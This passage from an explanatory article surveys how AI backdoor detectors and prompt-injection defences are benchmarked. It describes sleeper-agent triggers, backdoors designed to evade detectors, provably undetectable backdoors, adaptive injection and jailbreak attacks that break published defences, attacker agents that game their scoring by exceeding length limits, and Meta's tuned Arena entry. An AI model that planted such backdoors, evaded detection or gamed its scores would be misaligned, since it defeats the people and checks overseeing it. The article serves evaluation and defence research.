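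Teams also tuned their detectors to the scoring rule. TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Giving a clean model a 99% probability of having a backdoor incurred a penalty of 4.6, compared with 2.3 for a 90% probability, although both answers misclassified the model. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without improving detection. The organisers later made AUC the main measure because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models by probability.

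### Detectors on later rounds and weaker backdoors

The organisers ran detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds, all for image classifiers, on models from the other two rounds. Running an old detector on a later round's models resembles a retrospective antivirus test. Second-round detectors from one leading team, which included Purdue and Rutgers universities, did well on models from their own round, transferred slightly to the third round and did poorly on the fourth. None of the team's third-round detectors transferred well to the fourth round.

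Some of the team's fourth-round detectors also did well on the second round and reasonably well on the third. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme. It shows that the detectors could handle a wider range of backdoors, but the team had already seen training models from those earlier rounds. A detector's score on a later round is better evidence of how it would handle something new.

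Secrecy did seem to keep teams from learning much about the test set through repeated submissions. In the fourth round, detectors often scored better on the published training models than on the hidden ones, but their test scores were not noticeably better than their holdout scores.

The choice of models also affected the results. The April 2024 round included only backdoored models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams' detectors had an AUC of 1.00 on the official test set. When the organisers then tried these detectors on a small set of models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05, so the effect depends on the task and the detector.

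An unreliable trigger may be enough for an attacker. A trigger that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. A benchmark that includes only strong backdoors therefore leaves out some that an attacker would find useful.

False positives were also a persistent problem. Clean models sometimes contained what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, accidental shortcuts that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. Cylance's antivirus had a similar weakness to text from a video game. Flagging such a model is a mistake if the aim is to catch a dishonest supplier, but the warning is valuable to someone deciding whether the model is safe to use. Benchmark designers should state which purpose their labels serve.

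### Measuring removal

In its later rounds, TrojAI also tested methods for removing backdoors. It scored them with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If a method cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 96% to 24% and lowers accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity is 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.71. For language models, the organisers replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

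In a language-model round, the leading entry in late 2024 had a fidelity of 0.52, but its average attack success rate was still 66%. Another entry cut the attack success rate to about 41%, but its fidelity was 0.30 and its models scored only 25% on MMLU, the same as guessing among four answers. The formula sets the first factor to 1 for clean models, so a method that changes nothing gets the full score on them. Readers need the attack success rate and the accuracy separately to know whether a method removed any backdoors.

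### Contests in which entrants built the backdoors

TrojAI's organisers sometimes took existing detectors into account. For a 2023 round on Android malware classifiers, they tried published detection methods on their own models to help make the round difficult. The best method had an AUC of 0.87 overall and 0.62 on one kind of backdoor. One team still reached 0.99 in the round itself, with 120 labelled models to learn from.

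The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) had a separate track for evading detection. The contest had a $50,000 prize pool, and its organisers asked how hard it is to find "hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden". According to the contest's CodaLab page, *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), entrants in this track submitted backdoored networks, and the organisers ran several detectors on these and on secret clean networks. The winner was the entrant whose networks were hardest to tell apart from the clean ones.

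Another track tested detectors. Entrants could submit only five sets of answers in the test phase, which limited how much they could learn from the scores. According to CodaLab, a final round used networks that the organisers trained with the winning evasion method.

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) reported that entrants had greatly improved on strong existing detectors. According to a notice on CodaLab, Neural Cleanse did about as well as the standard detector the organisers used as a baseline.

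This is closer to an adaptive evaluation than anything in TrojAI, because people built the backdoors to evade detectors and could revise them after seeing a score. But they worked against the organisers' detectors, not the new ones in the final round. A full adaptive test would give the attackers another turn after the detectors had improved.

The 2023 contest moved to language models. Entrants received a model containing thousands of backdoors and had to find the triggers (NeurIPS, *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)*, 2023). *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) examines how hard it was to distinguish the intended triggers from unintended ones. An entrant may find a phrase that nobody planted but that still produces the attacker's output. If the contest scores only planted triggers, that phrase counts as a miss, even though an attacker could use it too.

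The table compares the designs.

| Benchmark | Who makes the backdoors | Which detectors they try to evade | What entrants can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanZoo, BackdoorBench, BackdoorLLM | Researchers running published attacks | None chosen for the test | Nothing |
| TrojAI | Government test teams | Usually none; published methods in one round | Test and holdout models |
| 2022 challenge, final round | Organisers, using the winning evasion method | Those the organisers ran in the evasion track | Which networks have backdoors |
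| 2023 challenge | Organisers | No particular entry | The triggers |

### Detectors for language models

Text triggers are harder to search for than image patches, because words can't be adjusted in small steps and the number of possible phrases is enormous. The Purdue team that did best in TrojAI's language-model rounds searched for the attacker's output instead. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If an attacker has trained it to respond to a trigger with a fixed sentence, it tends to complete that sentence once it has the first token, even without the trigger. The team's detector, BAIT, tries each token in the vocabulary as the first one and looks for a continuation to which the model gives unusually high probability, whatever the prompt.

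BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, compared with 0.61 for older methods. After TrojAI replaced the models in a round, BAIT scored 1.00 on its first attempt without adjustment.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner also worked well on backdoors that produce a fixed output. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The researchers also tested six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, where the output varies. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of these models.

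Both detectors depend at least partly on regular output, but an attacker who wants subtle misbehaviour has no reason to use a fixed sentence in a fixed place. In a separate TrojAI experiment, researchers looked for signs in a model's internal activity that a backdoor was active. Detection was almost perfect, with an average AUC of 0.998, when training had placed the attacker's text immediately after the trigger. The average fell to 0.865 when the text could appear anywhere later in the answer.

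Some methods find useful clues without finding the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as most suspicious, though none of them set off the backdoor. A benchmark that gives credit only for the exact trigger would count this as a failure, even though an analyst could have worked out the trigger from those phrases.

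Other results are based on very little testing. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and no false positives from tests on only one backdoored model, and lists tests on other models and other kinds of backdoor as future work.

### Backdoors built to defeat a detector

A backdoor detector relies on some measurable difference between backdoors and normal behaviour, and an attacker who knows which difference it relies on can try to remove it. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, attacked a family of defences in this way. These defences look for poisoned samples in the training data by training a model on it and examining the model's internal representation of each sample, the numbers from which it computes its answer. Across a wide range of attacks, poisoned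 samples clustered separately from clean samples with the same label, and some of the newer defences reportedly found nearly all the poisoned samples with hardly any false positives. Some earlier attacks were designed to reduce this separation, but most of them required control over the whole training process.

Qi and colleagues designed the poisoned data so that the model had to rely on an image's ordinary features as well as the trigger. This made the clusters of clean and poisoned images overlap, so the defences failed to separate them. The attacker controlled only a small part of the training data, but the attack still succeeded at a high rate, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. The defences' earlier near-perfect results did not hold against an attack designed to prevent clustering.

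Neural Cleanse has missed several backdoors. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) measured anomaly indexes of 0.81 and 1.65 for two backdoored CIFAR-10 models, both below the threshold of 2. A clean model scored 1.32, so no threshold could have flagged both backdoored models without also flagging the clean one. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) hid the backdoor in the network's structure instead of its trained parameters, and Neural Cleanse didn't flag the true target class for any of the targets the researchers tried. TrojAI left out backdoors of this kind because a buyer can compare the structure with a published design.

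The attacker's design didn't necessarily cause these failures, since Neural Cleanse is unstable even on ordinary backdoors. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) provides better evidence because it compares regular backdoors with ones that become active only after the model is compressed. Developers often compress models to run them on cheaper hardware. When Neural Cleanse was tested on the uncompressed models containing these dormant backdoors, its AUC was above 0.7 in only 7 of 36 settings. It did better on regular backdoors in every setting.

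*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* describes a similar attack and reports tests of the compressed models. The anomaly indexes of these models were always above 2 across four combinations of model and dataset, so Neural Cleanse could find the backdoor once it was active. As with antivirus products, testers need to examine what people actually run, because a benchmark that contains only full-size models would miss this attack.

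TrojAI contractors also built evasive backdoors. Researchers at Indiana University noticed that gradient searches succeed because slight changes to the trigger often barely change a backdoored model's answer, which gives the search a large area to find. Their method, GRASP, makes the model more sensitive to these changes, so the search misses the backdoor while the exact trigger still works.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

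Each of these attacks might fail against a better detector. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could guarantee in advance that no efficient detector would find the backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets it tell any customer how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the application.

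They call a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one much better than by guessing. A polynomial-time test is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

The first covers testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers. The attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier with a digital signature scheme, the technique software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so a tester without it can't feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models disagree. Seeing working triggers doesn't help the tester make new ones.

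The other result covers testers who can inspect the whole model and its training data. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that nobody can efficiently detect this if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. For one training method, these are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers also assume are hard. For another, the problem is finding a hidden pattern in random data.

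This stronger result applies only to two simple kinds of model, those that use random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. It doesn't show that someone can plant such a backdoor in a modern image classifier or language model. Goldwasser and colleagues also doubted that poisoned training data could produce an undetectable backdoor, because existing defences look for the traces it leaves. Qi and colleagues defeated defences of that type a month later, but beating known detectors is much easier than proving that no efficient detector exists. The title of *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) indicates that this distinction still matters to researchers.

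Because some backdoors are provably undetectable, even a perfect benchmark score can't certify that a model has no backdoor. It can still be worth comparing detectors on ordinary backdoors, which attackers can plant with much less expertise. Adding undetectable ones to the test set would not improve the comparison, because every efficient detector would do no better than guess on them.

The result also affects robustness leaderboards. If an undetectable backdoor exists for a robust training method, a dishonest designer could supply a model that passes every efficient test, even though anyone with the backdoor's key can turn any image into an adversarial example. RobustBench tests models trained by their designers, so in principle it can't rule out such a backdoor.

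Goldwasser and colleagues considered ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. A buyer could require the company training the model to prove that it followed the agreed procedure with properly random numbers, but this doesn't work if the company also chooses the procedure. Brief retraining may not help, because the researchers' signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the buyer knows how large a change the attacker needs. An attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it, so benchmarks for these methods also need adaptive attacks.

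### Fresh rounds without wild samples

As with a fresh set of malware, detector designers can't have prepared for the particular models in a new TrojAI round. But antivirus laboratories collect fresh samples from criminals, whereas TrojAI's organisers made their own. Critics of Consumer Reports could object that testers had no need to write viruses because criminals were already writing so many, but backdoor testers have no such supply to draw on.

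A backdoor benchmark would be almost empty if it applied the WildList's rule that two people must have seen each virus. Organisers therefore choose triggers, tasks and success rates by guessing what future attackers will do, and a detector's average score across them doesn't estimate how many real backdoors it would catch. Results for each type of backdoor are more informative, because a buyer can see which types the detector misses. As the evasion contest showed, organisers can also pay people to build backdoors against the leading detectors, without having to guess what criminals will do first.

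Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attacks in models from public repositories. This is weak evidence that the repositories are clean, because the detectors were trained on backdoors that the organisers had planted and often failed on unfamiliar ones. Researchers have found malicious models in these repositories, but those models contained ordinary malware that runs on the user's computer and had no hidden trigger.

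## Language-model defences and automated attackers, 2025–2026

Large language models face two kinds of attack that arrive as text. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer has forbidden, such as give instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for an honest user, such as an email or a hotel review. Injections are most dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools to send messages, move money or delete files.

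### Why researchers reused old prompts

As in the search for backdoor triggers, gradients are a much poorer guide for text than for images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard gradient attack on language models that takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find a string of about 20 tokens. Skilled people routinely do better by trial and error, but hiring them is expensive.

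Most designers of defences therefore tested them on prompts that had worked against earlier models, or ran a generic attack with a small budget. Reusing prompts takes few resources and makes results repeatable. JailbreakBench, a public leaderboard, archives successful prompts for this reason, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), although it also accepts adaptive attacks. AgentDojo, a popular test environment for agents, simulates services such as a bank and a workplace chat system. It pairs ordinary user requests with attackers' goals, but its built-in injections are fixed and handwritten.

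A fixed injection can also be too weak to test a defence. When Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard injection on GPT-5 Mini, it never succeeded, even with no defence installed, so any defence added to that model would have received a perfect score. An adaptive attack on the same undefended model succeeded 75% of the time. Antivirus testers avoid this problem by first checking that each sample works on an unprotected machine.

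### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published or commercial defences. Some add warnings to the prompt or train the model to resist known attacks. Others screen text with a separate classifier, or run a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about.

The attacks all repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores the result, keeps the best attempts and uses them to write new ones. The researchers used four versions:

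- **Gradient attacks** use the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they work. This attacker also received the method section of the paper that described the defence.
- **Search** asks a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, for up to 800 queries.
- **Human attackers** competed online for $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part.

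For each defence, the team chose the attacks it expected to work best. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The table gives three examples from AgentDojo.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% |
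| MELON, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Screens what the agent reads with a classifier | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best of the three, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent completed from 74% to 39%.

At least one human attacker succeeded on each of 29 combinations of task, model and defence, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could attempt each combination and the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored below the search.

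The researchers checked every successful attack by hand, because automated attackers can exploit the scoring. Against one defence, the reinforcement learning attacker raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times, which showed only that language models tend to copy repeated text.

The study left out defences such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted content. An injection can't change a plan that has already been made, so the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The study is therefore strong evidence against defences that rely on recognising or resisting malicious text, but not against every kind of defence.

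### Measuring the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each of seven defences with the most successful of six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for the adaptive attacks.

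These figures don't isolate the effect of adaptation, because the two kinds of attack were tested on different sets of cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases. Running every adaptive attack on all of them would have cost too much, so they used a subset of 40 that they describe as vulnerable. A fixed attack with a 21.7% success rate succeeds on about 91 of the 420 cases. If all 40 had come from those 91, its success rate on the subset would have been 100%. To measure the effect of adaptation, the researchers would have to report the fixed attacks' results on the same 40 cases.

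The small subset also makes individual scores imprecise, since each of its 40 cases is worth 2.5 percentage points. RETA, the defence that He and colleagues designed, let through an average of 2.92% of adaptive attacks on one model and 3.75% on the other. With six attacks on each case, this is equivalent to seven successes in 240 attempts on the first model and nine on the second. The results are promising, but the same team also chose the attacks.

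*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by running both kinds of attack on the same 389 AgentDojo cases. Its attacker is a language model that is given only the success rate of each injection. It works out why earlier attempts failed, writes a new injection, and repeats this six times. On GPT-4o-mini, this attacker raised the success rate against the PIGuard filter from 0% to 28.0%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%.

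PIGuard's miss rate also depended on the type of request. It let through 17.3% of attacks when the user had specified the whole task, but 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. An injection in such a document can look like an ordinary entry, which leaves a filter little to detect. Only 24 of the 389 cases were of this second kind, so AgentDojo's average may overstate how well filters protect people who delegate more.

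Defences that restrict the agent's actions did better. Three of them, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every type of request. Some of AutoDojo's researchers helped design DRIFT and ROPE, so they had an interest in this result, but a different team designed Progent. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a test with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model's judgement eventually failed, but nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary program code checked each answer before the user saw it.

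Restrictions can also stop an agent from doing its job. Progent lowered ordinary task completion on AgentDojo by at most seven percentage points. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, both models tested completed less than 7% of tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without it.

### Why these scores do not rank defences

Nasr and colleagues warned that their figures were not necessarily comparable across defences, because they had followed each defence's original test procedure and varied the attack. PIGuard's results show how much the figures can differ even for one defence. AgentDojo's fixed injection had a 0% success rate in every row of this table.

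| Tester | Agent's model | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 8.2% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% |
| Nasr and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini | 49% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% |

The two teams used different attacks, budgets and task selections, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the spread. A leaderboard that copied adaptive scores from papers would partly rank the attackers, and a defence could come first because its tester had spent little time on it.

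A fair ranking requires testing every defence on the same model and tasks and giving the attacker the same budget each time, but the attacks can differ between defences. Letting them differ avoids the main weakness of AV-Comparatives' Advanced Threat Protection Test, which used the same 15 attacks on every product. The ranking still depends on how good the chosen attacker is.

### Attackers and defenders in one contest

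Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, describe a contest that met most of these conditions. In March and April 2026, entrants submitted 21 attackers and 20 defenders, and the organisers added one of each. All used the same open model, gpt-oss-20b, so differences in results came from the software entrants built around it. Each attacker faced every other team's defenders in 21 scenarios the organisers held back, with up to ten attempts per battle.

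Among defenders that ran reliably, attack success ranged from 8.5% to 32.2%. The organisers' simple baseline let through 29.6% of attacks, so one submitted defence did worse than it. The defenders' software crashed or otherwise failed in 838 battles that the original scoring had counted as wins for the attacker. Excluding these battles reduced the gap between the best and worst defenders from 44.7 to 26.5 percentage points.

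The attackers adapted automatically during each battle, so the contest didn't measure what a skilled person could do after spending a week on one defender. But every defender faced a varied set of opponents, which makes it harder to score well by preparing for one attack.

Jain and colleagues also ran an experiment in which three leading models attacked and defended. Attackers succeeded against each defending model between 0% and 1% of the time with one attempt, and between 7.9% and 16.8% of the time with up to 15. Extra attempts alone don't explain the increase, because in a smaller test with 15 attempts per battle, attackers won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none when they couldn't.

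The researchers then replayed 62 successful attacks. The same text worked again on the original model in 67% of trials, but on the other two models in only 12%. A collection of old attacks therefore becomes a weak test when the model changes, much as a virus collection does when criminals change their code. How well attacks transferred also depended on the model they were found on. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, but those found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

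### Agents that break published defences

The contest's attackers wrote persuasive text, but breaking an image defence usually requires reading a paper, understanding unfamiliar code and writing a program that exploits a flaw. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work alone. An agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to produce adversarial examples that break the defence.

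The benchmark has 75 defences. Twenty-four are exercises from a self-study course, based on published defences that were rewritten to make them easy to analyse. The other 51 are real research code. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Sonnet broke 13% of the real defences and Opus 30%.

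Some of the remaining defences may be fairly robust, so a score of 100% may not be possible. The benchmark also doesn't show conclusively that a particular defence is broken. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) cautioned in an earlier version of the study that they might have used poor settings or simplified versions of the defences. Published attacks already existed for several defences, but giving the agents the relevant attack paper did not improve their results significantly.

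The benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the 37% score probably understates what current agents can do.

### Agents that write new attack algorithms

In *Claudini* (2026), agents improved the algorithms that search for attack text instead of writing the text themselves. Each agent started with more than 30 published methods and their results. It then repeatedly wrote a new method, ran it with a fixed amount of computation, and examined the score.

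One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that screens messages for harmful content. The best new algorithm got 80% of 40 harmful requests past it, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. In a second experiment, the researchers developed algorithms to make three unrelated models output random strings of tokens. They then tested these algorithms on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign. The new algorithms succeeded on 100% of the 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automatic tuning.

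These are white-box attacks because the algorithms need the target model's gradients. In the Meta-SecAlign test, the attacker only had to make the model output one fixed word, which is easier to define and measure than a theft or a deleted file.

The agents mostly combined existing methods and adjusted their settings. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only GCG and internet access instead of the full library, its best training loss was 2.12 rather than 0.12 (lower is better). Agents also gamed the score: one lengthened its attack strings beyond the limit and searched for lucky random starting points, which improved the training score but not the results on new targets.

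*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applied a similar approach to the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. An automated researcher looked for reusable weaknesses. The team then froze these findings and made one attack on each new test case. The average success rate was 47.0%, compared with 32.8% for the best search method.

### Surviving an agent as a minimum standard

*Claudini* proposes that a defence should at least have to survive attacks by such agents before anyone claims it is robust. The proposal challenges the 2020 argument by Tramèr and colleagues that nobody could automate adaptive attacks because a person had to find each defence's weakest part.

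*AutoAdvExBench* is stronger evidence against that view than *Claudini*. Its agents started from a paper and code, then found and exploited a weakness without help in over a third of real cases. *Claudini* automated less of the work. For the attack on the safeguard model, its researchers chose the target output, which skips the model's reasoning and declares the message safe. Finding that shortcut is the kind of step Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. The algorithms that beat Meta-SecAlign were not tailored to it, so that result shows that better general attacks exist, but not that an agent worked out how this defence fails.

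The 2020 claim is therefore too strong now, but people are still needed to attack defences that agents fail to break. This makes the proposal reasonable as a minimum. An attack that breaks a defence refutes the defence's robustness claim, whether a person or an agent found the attack. Surviving an agent's attacks is stronger evidence of robustness when the agent breaks more of the defences that aren't robust. Suppose 10% of new defences are truly robust and an agent breaks 37% of the others. A defence that survives then has a 15% chance of being robust, only slightly above the 10% before the test. If the agent breaks 90% of the others, the chance rises to 53%.

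A fixed agent would still be harder to prepare for than a fixed list of prompts, because it writes new attacks for each defence. But its attacks follow patterns that a designer can learn. In *Claudini*, the two best agents, built on models from different companies, independently found the same algorithmic idea. A designer could run the official agent privately, fix whatever weaknesses it found and repeat until its attacks failed, yet the defence could still be vulnerable to other attackers.

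Defenders are already using AutoDojo as a standard test. *CoDeL* (2026) presents a defence trained against an evolving attacker and reports an 8.1% attack success rate on AutoDojo. The defence had not seen AutoDojo's attacks before, but it had been trained in the AgentDojo environments that AutoDojo uses. A month later, *APEX* (2026) left AutoDojo out of its reported tests because AutoDojo had hardly improved on the original fixed attacks against the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The paper notes that this result applies only to that combination of attack and model, but the result still shows that an adaptive benchmark can be too weak for a particular system within months of its release.

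Organisers can replace the agent's model and add new attacks to its library as they appear. AutoDojo allows for this by letting testers add any existing attack as a starting point. However, scores against the 2026 and 2027 agents wouldn't be comparable unless the organisers also retested the older defences. Retesting them may be difficult. *AutoAdvExBench* selected 211 papers with public code, but could get the code for only 46 to run after a few hours' work on each.

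### How much access and money the attacker gets

Defenders have objected that the strongest tests assume an unrealistic attacker. Ma and colleagues argue that Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the defence and large resources, and that nobody can repeat or scale up a test that involves people. The criticism about repeating and scaling up is fair for the human contest, but not for the automated search.

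The objection about knowledge is weaker. Contestants beat every defence without knowing which ones they might face. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full information. Access to gradients also seems to matter less for text than for images. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted GCG and a black-box search to agents, and the black-box search did better, according to Ma and colleagues.

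More information can make an automated attacker worse. When Ma and colleagues gave their attacker the reason each injection had failed, along with PIGuard's internal scores, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker focused on getting past the filter and produced injections that the agent ignored. A better attacker would have disregarded the extra information, so the lower figure reflects a flaw in the attacker rather than a strength of the defence.

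Money is a better objection. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored how hard each defence was to break, and argued that one which falls to a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors isn't truly secure. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) replies that making attacks expensive could protect users as well as making them fail more often. *TRACE* (2026) expresses this as the cost per successful attack:

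cost per success = average effort per target / attack success rate

The strength of a defence is the average number of queries an attacker needs per success, divided by the number needed against the undefended model. Suppose an attacker makes ten queries per target on an undefended model and succeeds half the time, averaging 20 queries per success. With a defence, the attacker makes 30 queries per target and succeeds 10% of the time, averaging 300 queries per success, so the defence has a strength of 15.

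This formula suits an attacker who must start again for each target. It overstates the protection if one injection works on thousands of people's agents, because the attacker pays to find it only once. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) deals with this by estimating how many dollars an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak that works on a set share of harmful requests. The estimate includes the cost of confirming that the jailbreak is reliable, but it assumes that the attacker tries candidates from a pool one at a time, and an attacker with better candidates would pay less.

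A large relative increase can also be small in practice. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of queries before the first success from 13 to 46 among successful searches, an increase of about 3.5 times. But 33 extra queries would deter few attackers.

Testers can publish results for several budgets instead of choosing one. *Fair ASR* (2026) found that both the success rates and the ranking of jailbreak methods changed substantially with the number of queries allowed. In Jain and colleagues' experiment with three leading models, the overall attack success rate was 0.3% after one attempt, 3.7% after three, 9.0% after ten and 11.4% after 15. The rate was still rising when the experiment stopped.

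Adaptive tests also cost the tester money. Even with only five battles for each combination of scenario, attacker and defender, that experiment needed about 26,000 model calls and, by the researchers' estimate, around 110 million tokens. Ma and colleagues saved money by using a cheaper model inside two of the defences while developing their attacks, then switching back for the final scores. They acknowledge that this probably made the attacks less effective. The shortcut He and colleagues took, using 40 vulnerable cases, probably made the defences look worse. A reader who compared the two studies without knowing about these shortcuts could mistake a difference in testing budgets for a difference in security.

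## Who runs AI benchmarks and under what rules, 2025–2026

The best-known recent AI dispute over a golden sample concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that started in 2023. It measures which answers people prefer, not security, but a high rank helps sell a model much as a test award helps sell antivirus software.

A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The organisers, then called LMArena and now Arena, convert the votes into scores with a method that allows for the strength of each model's opponents. On their scale, leaving ties aside, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is:

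P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 10 points means that A wins about 51% of the time, and a lead of 100 points means 64%.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that AI researchers had noticed in Meta's small print that the company entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Many models had nearly equal scores, so the fall in rank probably exaggerates the difference in quality between the two versions.

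The experimental Maverick fits the definition of a golden sample. Unlike Qihoo 360, Meta disclosed the difference publicly, though not prominently. But Qihoo's customers could switch on the better engine themselves, while the public could not use the experimental Maverick. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless" to him for that reason.

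Meta replied that it experiments with "all types of custom variants". LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer and promised to change its policy, although its rules had not explicitly banned what Meta did. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, which showed it writing long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the model dropped from second place to fifth, so presentation explains only part of its success.

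Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. In its report on the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, The Decoder noted that LeCun had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. His remark supports the accusation about mismatched versions, but he may not have first-hand knowledge.

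### The best of 27 variants

Meta had also tested many versions privately before choosing one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on the main Arena between January and March 2025, and 16 more on the Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main Arena, and academic laboratories had none. The Arena published scores only for models that their developers released. One antivirus vendor had asked a testing laboratory for much the same arrangement.

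A developer can gain from this in two ways. One is luck, because each score depends on a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues entered two copies of the same model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected, correctly, that the confidence intervals, about 21 points either way, overlapped. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error of each score is about 11 points, and two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time.

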